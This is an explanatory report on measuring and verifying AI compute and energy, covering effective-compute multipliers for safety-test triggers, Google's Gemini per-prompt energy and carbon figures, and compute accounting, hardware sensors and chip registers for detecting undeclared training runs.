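Suppose a company last tested a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute, and its next run uses 2 × 10²⁵ physical operations. The table is in units of 10²⁵ operations.

| Multiplier | Effective compute | Increase since the last test | Reaches a fourfold trigger? | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1× | No | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3× | No | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10× | Yes | 18 |

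The logs are the same in every row. Under a fourfold trigger, the company has to test again only if it estimates the multiplier at 4 or more. Under OpenAI's original twofold trigger, a multiplier of 3 would also have required a new test.

The last column shows the claimed saving, which is the compute the reference algorithm would have used minus the compute the run used. Carbon offsets are calculated with the same subtraction. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 10 makes the claimed saving 4.5 times as large.

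We can't tell from the published rates of progress which row is right. If the company's methods are a year newer than the reference, the interval from Ho and colleagues runs from 1.8 to 6.3, which spans the trigger. A company can make a better estimate by measuring its own model's loss instead of relying on an average for the whole field. But it also needs a curve showing what loss the reference algorithm would reach with each amount of compute, and small errors in that curve change the multiplier a lot. If the loss above the minimum falls in proportion to compute^−0.05, as in the earlier example, a curve that is 6 percent higher raises the multiplier from 3 to 10.

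### Where it resembles a forest baseline

A company that calculates effective compute picks the reference algorithm, much as forest developers picked their reference areas. When the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, this choice can affect a trigger for new tests, which depends on the ratio between two models' effective compute. An advantage over the reference cancels out of that ratio only if it is the same for both models. In the invented example, two models differ 3.5-fold when measured against the newer algorithm and 4.5-fold against the older one, so only the older reference would trigger new tests.

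Estimates for the largest models also require extrapolation, because researchers usually have results for an outdated algorithm only at sizes people once trained. They have to extend its loss curve by several orders of magnitude, much as forest developers projected past rates of clearing into the future. Loss curves are much more regular than deforestation, but the 6 percent example shows how regular they would need to be for the extrapolation to be accurate.

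The company also makes the estimate, and under Anthropic's 2024 policy it would have chosen the datasets and their weights. As with legal thresholds, it could gain from an error in either direction. A low multiplier lets it train for longer before it has to test again, while a high one may impress investors. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI manipulated its figures. A bad estimate would also have done less damage than a bad baseline, because it could only change the date of a test, and Anthropic's calendar rule limited the delay.

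### Running the missing experiment

A company that still has its old training code can run the old algorithm again, whereas nobody can rerun a forest's past decade without its conservation project. Rerunning the algorithm takes little compute at small sizes. Two runs of 10²³ operations, one with each algorithm, would together use 1 percent of the compute of the run in the example.

Testing a multiplier at full size is seldom practical. To confirm a multiplier of 10, the company would have to train with the reference algorithm for 2 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times the original run and twice California's threshold. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, that would take roughly 160 million chip-hours, or about $320 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would produce a model no better than the one the company already had.

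The company could use less compute by working in the other direction, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. It could train with the new algorithm only until the model matched the one it last tested. If the reference algorithm produced that earlier model, a multiplier of 10 means that the new algorithm should match it after 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and a multiplier of 3 means about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Either run would take less compute than the planned one. The company should compare finished models, since Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model tested partway through training may underperform. The experiment would measure the multiplier, but only at the old model's level. If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, the figure will be too low for the full run.

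A company can also check its extrapolation by fitting the reference curve to runs of up to 10²² operations, predicting the loss at 10²³, and then training a model at that scale. Forest baselines can be tested in a similar way on land without projects, but that requires finding a suitable forest and waiting ten years. A bad prediction at 10²³ would be a clear warning, though a good one wouldn't guarantee a good prediction at 10²⁶.

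Outsiders usually can't check how much a company's algorithms have improved, because companies keep them secret. Logs are enough to check physical compute, but to check algorithmic gains an auditor would also need the old and new training code, suitable data and some chips.

### Reporting the loss instead

Developers could avoid much of the problem by publishing the loss without converting it into compute, as *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, and to use it in shared safety standards. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI published its own internal measurements with the proposal, even though they help competitors judge its position.

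Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such metric. He also quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the acceleration in AI research.

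Perplexity is measured on an existing model, so it doesn't require a reference algorithm or an extrapolated curve. But it misses what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training. Someone also has to choose the test text and keep it out of every developer's training data, because a model trained on it would appear better than it is.

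## Google's energy figure for a Gemini prompt

In August 2025 Google published the electricity used by a typical prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant. Google based the figure on power readings from its own servers, so this step didn't require estimating what would otherwise have happened. It then used the readings to report a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt and a very small carbon footprint, but both results depend on further choices. Power readings can't show whether a clean power purchase or an AI product lowered anyone's emissions, because that requires estimating what would have happened without it.

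### What the meters covered

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) estimates that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The researchers, all at Google, measured the power going into each server and multiplied it by the time the server spent on a given model. They added the data centre's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. They also included the energy used by supporting models that sort and score prompts.

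| Watt-hours per prompt | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Elsworth and colleagues also give a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which is closer to what most outside studies measure. Counting only the AI chips lowers the headline figure from 0.24 to 0.14, and including only the data centres that used the least energy per prompt lowers it to 0.10. Google led with the 0.24 figure, although it could have reported less than half that without falsifying a reading.

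Even the full boundary excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google, and it covers only text. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists typical values of 1.2 watt-hours for generating an image and 124 watt-hours for a short video.

Outsiders can't inspect Google's meters, but the figure is plausible. Bahi finds that five independent estimates for ordinary chat services agree within a factor of 1.8. Many earlier estimates were much higher, partly because they ignored batching, in which a chip processes many prompts at once. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calculates that this omission inflated some of them by a factor of 4 to 20.

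### Typical prompts and total energy

To calculate Google's median, Elsworth and colleagues worked out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and found the one that answered the middle prompt. The published figure is that model's average, not the energy of the middle prompt itself. They rejected an overall mean because a small share of prompts, such as very long ones, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user.

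The median is a reasonable measure of the energy an ordinary prompt uses. But total energy is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean, so nobody can calculate Gemini's total from the median. Google could publish the mean as well, since its method already adds up the energy of every model.

In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) criticise a *Washington Post* article that multiplied a median to equate 100 questions with heating a burrito. They modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the 10 percent of requests that used the most energy accounted for about 60 percent of the electricity. One visible prompt can also set off several calls to a model, especially when an AI agent does the work. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts would miss about 70 percent of the electricity at present,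 and 93 percent in a scenario of heavy use in 2030. These percentages depend on an assumed mix of tasks, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size. Bahi's typical values also suggest an underestimate. They are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for an answer that involves long reasoning and 150 for a task given to a coding agent.

Other companies have published less. Bahi names only OpenAI and the French company Mistral as having released figures for a single answer. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain what it included, so nobody can properly compare it with Google's median. Amazon's cloud business launched a tool in April 2026 that shows customers their emissions by service and region, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). An outside firm verified the tool,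 but the tool doesn't give a figure per token. Microsoft's equivalent doesn't separate AI from other services.

### The 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The May 2024 figure must therefore have been about 7.9 watt-hours, more than twice an early outside estimate of 3 watt-hours for ChatGPT.

| Possible cause | Reported reduction |
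|---|---|
| Changes to the models | 23-fold |
| Keeping machines busier | 1.4-fold |
| More efficient chips | No separate figure |
| Compilers and other serving software | No separate figure |
| A different mix of prompts | No separate figure |

Multiplying 23 by 1.4 gives about 32, which is nearly the whole fall, so any contribution from newer chips or shorter prompts must be almost entirely included in those two numbers. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the fall to software but also list Google's custom chips among the likely causes. They say the latest chip is 30 times as energy-efficient as the first one Google made publicly available, but that comparison doesn't show how much the chips serving Gemini improved in a year.

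The 23-fold reduction also isn't a gain for one model doing the same work, because Google trained smaller models to imitate its larger ones and used them to answer prompts. Its method of calculating the median can exaggerate the effect of such a switch. For example, a service might have a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 2.

| Prompts sent to the small model | Median by Google's method | Mean |
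|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| 51% | 0.2 | 1.08 |

Moving 2 percent of prompts to the small model cuts the median energy per prompt tenfold but total energy by only 3 percent. Google runs more models than this, and most of the fall in its median may well be real improvement. But without the mean or each model's share of prompts, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from sending prompts to different models.

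The 33-fold fall in the median compares two metered results. Calling it a 33-fold gain in efficiency is a stronger claim, because it implies that the 2025 prompts would have used 33 times as much energy on the 2024 system. Google could test that by running the same sample of prompts through both systems, much as an AI developer can retrain a model with an old algorithm. Google would still have to decide how to credit the newer system for better answers.

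### Training energy and the choice of boundary

The share of emissions Google omits by excluding training depends on how many prompts a model answers. Bashir and colleagues calculate this share for a model whose training used about 45,000 megawatt-hours, enough energy for roughly 190 billion median Gemini prompts. Training accounts for 94 to 99 percent of the emissions per request at 10 million requests a day, and 6 to 25 percent at 2.5 billion a day. The higher figure in each range covers more of the project, including research outside the final training run.

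Developers who report training energy often count only the power that chips draw while working. For the language model BLOOM, that was 54.5 percent of the system's consumption, while idle servers used 32 percent and shared infrastructure 13.5 percent. Reported emissions rise fivefold, from 24.7 to 123.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, if the count covers the whole project and the manufacture of the hardware instead of only the working chips in the final run.

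AI chips account for 58 percent of Google's figure, a share similar to BLOOM's, but idle machines account for only about a tenth, compared with nearly a third of BLOOM's. An analyst who knows only the chips' consumption therefore can't safely estimate the total using a ratio from another system.

The local grid matters even more. BLOOM was trained in France on electricity that produced 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while the electricity used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 produced 429 grams, 7.5 times as much. Training GPT-3 emitted 502 tonnes, about 20 times as much as training BLOOM, but these figures imply it used only about 2.7 times the energy. Bashir and colleagues recommend reporting energy and emissions separately so that readers can tell whether low emissions come from an efficient model or a clean grid.

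### One meter reading, several carbon totals

Nearly every large organisation calculates its emissions by the rules of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that companies must report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity sources the company has paid for.

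Companies use certificates to show what renewable energy they have paid for. A generator receives one for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it produces. David Patterson, a co-author of Google's paper, explains in a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that a company can buy certificates with the electricity or separately. The company can use a certificate from a distant wind farm on the same continent to cancel the emissions from fossil power it consumed at another time of year.

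Google's emissions per kilowatt-hour depend heavily on the method. The last column applies the 2024 rates to a prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours.

| Method | 2023, grams per kWh | 2024, grams per kWh | Grams per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 345 | 0.083 |
| Purchases matched by hour and local grid | 212 | | |
| Market-based, matched over a year | 135 | 94 | 0.023 |

Google's paper uses the market-based rate and adds 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, to get 0.03 grams per prompt. The location-based rate would give about 0.09. Google also claims that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold over the year, helped by a 1.4-fold improvement in its market-based rate. Its location-based rate improved by only 6 percent, so most of the market-based improvement came from Google's purchases of clean power and how the rules credit them.

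The accounting method can also change how companies compare. In 2023 Google's location-based emissions were 9.3 million tonnes and Microsoft's were 8.1 million. Under the market-based method, Google's were 3.4 million and Microsoft's were 0.4 million. Microsoft had bought separate certificates equal to 53 percent of its energy use, and Google had bought none. Patterson works for Google, which has an interest in discrediting such certificates, but the totals come from the companies' own reports. He notes that Microsoft has since said it will stop buying them.

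*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts emissions from training Meta's Llama 3.3 at 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and effectively zero by the market-based method. Both totals can be correct, and an auditor with the meter readings, grid data and contracts could reproduce them. A market-based total of zero does not mean that the training caused no emissions.

### Did the purchase or the product change anything?

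Suppose a data centre uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces 3 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day.

| Calculation for one day | Tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Location-based emissions | 9.6 |
| Market-based emissions, matched over a year | 0 |
| Market-based emissions, matched by hour | 6.4 |
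| Reduction if the farm would have existed anyway | 0 |
| Reduction if the purchase caused the farm and it replaced average grid power | 9.6 |

Meter readings and accounting rules are enough to settle the first three rows. Hourly matching is stricter because solar power can't cover the 16 dark hours, but it doesn't show that the purchase led anyone to build the farm. To choose between the last two rows, somebody has to estimate what the developer would have done without the buyer, as Calel and colleagues did for Indian wind farms. Patterson argues that separate certificates are unlikely to lead to investment beyond what was already planned, because they are cheap and plentiful.

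Claims that AI avoided emissions elsewhere, like carbon offset claims, subtract actual emissions from an estimate of what they would have been otherwise. If a delivery company's emissions fall from 1,000 to 900 tonnes after it starts planning routes with AI, the software's seller might claim to have avoided 100 tonnes. But if the company had already ordered electric vans that would have lowered its emissions to 920 tonnes, the software avoided only 20. Fuel records show 900 tonnes in either case, so checking them wouldn't reveal the fivefold exaggeration.

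The delivery company has an advantage over a forest project, because it could introduce the software at randomly chosen depots and compare them with the others. This would give a good estimate of the effect on those depots, but it would miss some effects elsewhere, such as extra orders prompted by cheaper deliveries.

In draft slides for a working group, GHG Protocol (2025) proposed that companies use a separate statement about the impacts of their actions to report emissions avoided by the products they sell. GHG Protocol (2026) now advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and impacts separately, "without netting between categories". A seller that followed this advice could still publish the claim of 100 tonnes, but couldn't subtract those tonnes from its own data centres' emissions.

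### The unfinished revision of the electricity rules

The GHG Protocol's current electricity guidance dates from 2015. In October 2025, the Protocol proposed that large companies match their clean-power purchases to their consumption hour by hour, buying from sources that could plausibly deliver power to where they use it. Smaller organisations could keep matching annually, and existing long-term contracts could receive special treatment.

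Companies, industry groups and consultants submitted 62 percent of the nearly 1,100 responses, which came from 56 countries. Only 22 percent of respondents, and 12 percent of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents worried that hourly data would be expensive to collect and audit, and that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Many also argued that the market-based method is meant to describe what companies buy, so it needn't correspond to the power they physically use. Supporters said matching by time and place would make the figures more accurate and help finance new clean capacity. Some also wanted to count only purchases from newer projects.

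In July 2026 GHG Protocol's standards board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches to reflect different views of how purchases reduce emissions. The revision will become part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol plans to consult on a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the standard in the fourth quarter of 2028, at least a year later than it had expected.

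Some hourly reporting may arrive sooner. Trellis reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now. But Wright (2026) writes in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the initiative's new requirements will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates, as Stauffer (2026) describes in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

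## Proving that no training run was left out

Meters and logs can confirm only the work they cover. A developer could report one training run accurately and omit another that pushed a second model over the EU threshold. To rule that out, an inspector has to account for everything the developer's chips did, which is much harder than checking a declared run.

The usual proposal is compute accounting. Baker and colleagues describe a version of it for treaties between rival governments, and so does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A national regulator could use the same method. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the techniques they review need years of research before they can be used.

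### Balancing a cluster's books

The operator first declares its chips and every job they ran. Inspectors count the chips and multiply by the hours in the period to get the cluster's capacity. They check the declared jobs, for example by rerunning samples of them on a computer both sides trust, and then subtract:

unexplained chip-hours = capacity − verified jobs − verified idle time

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, there wasn't one on those chips.

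Suppose a cluster has 100,000 H100 chips, which supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run of 10²⁶ operations | 70.2 |
| Answering users' prompts | 100.0 |
| Experiments | 30.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 11.5 |
| Unexplained | 4.3 |
| Capacity | 216.0 |

Only 2 percent is unexplained, but that is as much as 2,000 chips could do in the whole 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation:

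4.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is more than half the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the remainder is larger than the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. The EU counts training compute cumulatively, so an equal gap in the next 90 days could take a hidden model past the threshold.

A fixed threshold requires more precise accounting as clusters grow. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 3.3 percent of this cluster's capacity, but only 0.33 percent of the capacity of a cluster ten times the size. California's higher threshold is easier to police on this cluster, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly a third of its capacity.

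### How many hours a job should take

Inspectors can count chip-hours fairly easily, but it is harder to tell whether a declared job really needed all the hours the operator assigned to it. Baker and colleagues suggest rearranging the hardware formula to calculate the hours from the work:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

They note that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. The declared run in the example needs 70.2 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation and 62.4 million at 45 percent. The difference of 7.8 million chip-hours is enough for a second run above the EU threshold, so a small disagreement about one job's utilisation can matter more than all the hours the operator failed to explain.

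Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume jobs ran efficiently, which makes it harder to hide other work. But an honest operator with slow software could not then account for all its hours. Inspectors could help it run its jobs faster, but between rival governments this would mean giving valuable expertise to the other side.

### Why the gap isn't a counterfactual

Inspectors can work out how long a job would have taken if it had run efficiently by running part of it on the same kind of chip and timing it.

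During the unexplained hours, each chip either ran something or sat idle. If it ran a hidden job, somebody started that job, and the chip drew power and exchanged data with other chips. An inspector with enough access could find out what happened, which isn't possible for a forest baseline because it describes what would have happened to the forest without the offset project.

A regulator that can't get enough access could assume the worst, as with unreliable sulphur monitors, and count the unexplained hours as if the chips had run at full speed. In the example, those hours would then come to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold.

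### Trials of outside sensors

Operators control their own logs, so researchers have been testing sensors that inspectors could control. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. The method used this pattern to detect at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

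With the most effective disguise tested, up to 13 percent of training runs went undetected over a full day, but in small-scale training this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same increase applied to the 2 percent remainder, its 6 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve only as much as 1.7 to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations of ordinary training.

These results don't show that a meter could find a run that small. In the simulations, the main job accounted for nine-tenths of the computing load's peak power, and several smaller training runs formed part of the normal background. Other work can also set off the meter if it has a similar rhythm, because the meter detects that rhythm rather than training itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate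 simulation.

A sensor on each chip gives a clearer signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. The detection software was trained only on permitted, declared work and raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern. It caught all 188 periods of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

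At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but a trial on one chip is still far from a working system. The trial also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

The monitor's success depended on a complete and honest recording of permitted work. With a faulty recording, it sometimes raised alarms almost constantly, which revealed the fault. In other cases it missed all the hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that the recording is complete before using it to check whether the operator declared every training run.

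Another 2026 design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched that traffic. The design doesn't address chips the operator never declared.

Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing the number of chips that need such close accounting. Operators could divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer text prompts, but the groups would exchange data too slowly to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limits might also rule out legitimate work with images or video, and they might be less effective against new training methods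 that need less communication.

### Records that already exist

Much of the evidence for compute accounting exists in some form, but usually for another purpose.

| Evidence | In use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Inventory logs at some approved foreign data centres | A central register of chips and their owners |
| Cloud records | Logs for billing and fraud detection | Regular audits of each customer's total compute |
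| Power data | Operators' own meters | Sensors that inspectors control |
| Signed hardware measurements | Security features in some AI chips | Chips that sign a complete record of their work |
| Whistleblowers | Reward programmes in other fields, such as finance | Regular private meetings between AI staff and inspectors |

Cloud providers are the easiest place to start, because they already record chip-hours to bill their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's compute with the hardware formula, check the sum of all jobs against the total hours billed, and report twice a year. A customer may rent from several providers, so someone would have to combine their records. Developers that own their chips have no such bills to check. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud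 access.

Chips could also keep the records themselves. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss hardware that could report the compute used in a form that outsiders can verify, but they treat it as a research problem. A digital signature can show which chip produced a record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the operator handed over every record. They also discuss a counter that can only go up, which could help. If a chip used it to number its records in order, a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing record.

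Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware, and fixing a design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing security features in a pilot with Anthropic, but to test models confidentially rather than to measure compute.

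A developer may find it harder to control its staff than its logs. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and a large hidden project would depend on many people keeping quiet. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. Employees could check the parts of a declaration that cover their own work without seeing the rest. How well this would work depends on how many people know about a hidden run and how loyal they are to the developer. Fewer people will know as AI takes over more of the engineering.

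### Chips that nobody registered

Compute accounting can balance for every declared cluster and still miss a training run on chips that nobody declared. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

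A hidden cluster could be small by the industry's standards. About 3,250 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, in 90 days. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If a register missed just 0.2 percent of that year's chips and one operator gathered them, that operator could have enough to cross the threshold.

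Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because it is becoming more feasible to train one model across several small sites. They think governments could set up a register of chips, their owners and their locations in less than a year. The United States already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from foreign data centres that hold a special export approval. Its other export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many the buyer still has.

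Once a register exists, inspectors can test it by sampling. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within a day or two. If 2 percent of 100,000 registered chips were missing, a request for 150 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. They expect little disruption because data centres already swap out faulty chips.

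Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing how long it takes to answer a signal from a known place. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Jensen Huang said in written testimony that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

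Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency at first relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

The most useful additional information about AI chips may come from the factories that make them. Checking a sample of registered chips can show that some are missing, but it can't detect chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues propose following samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, so that inspectors could compare the number made with the number registered or scrapped. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so new production is relatively easy to count. The millions of chips already sold are harder to count because someone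 would have to find out where they are now.
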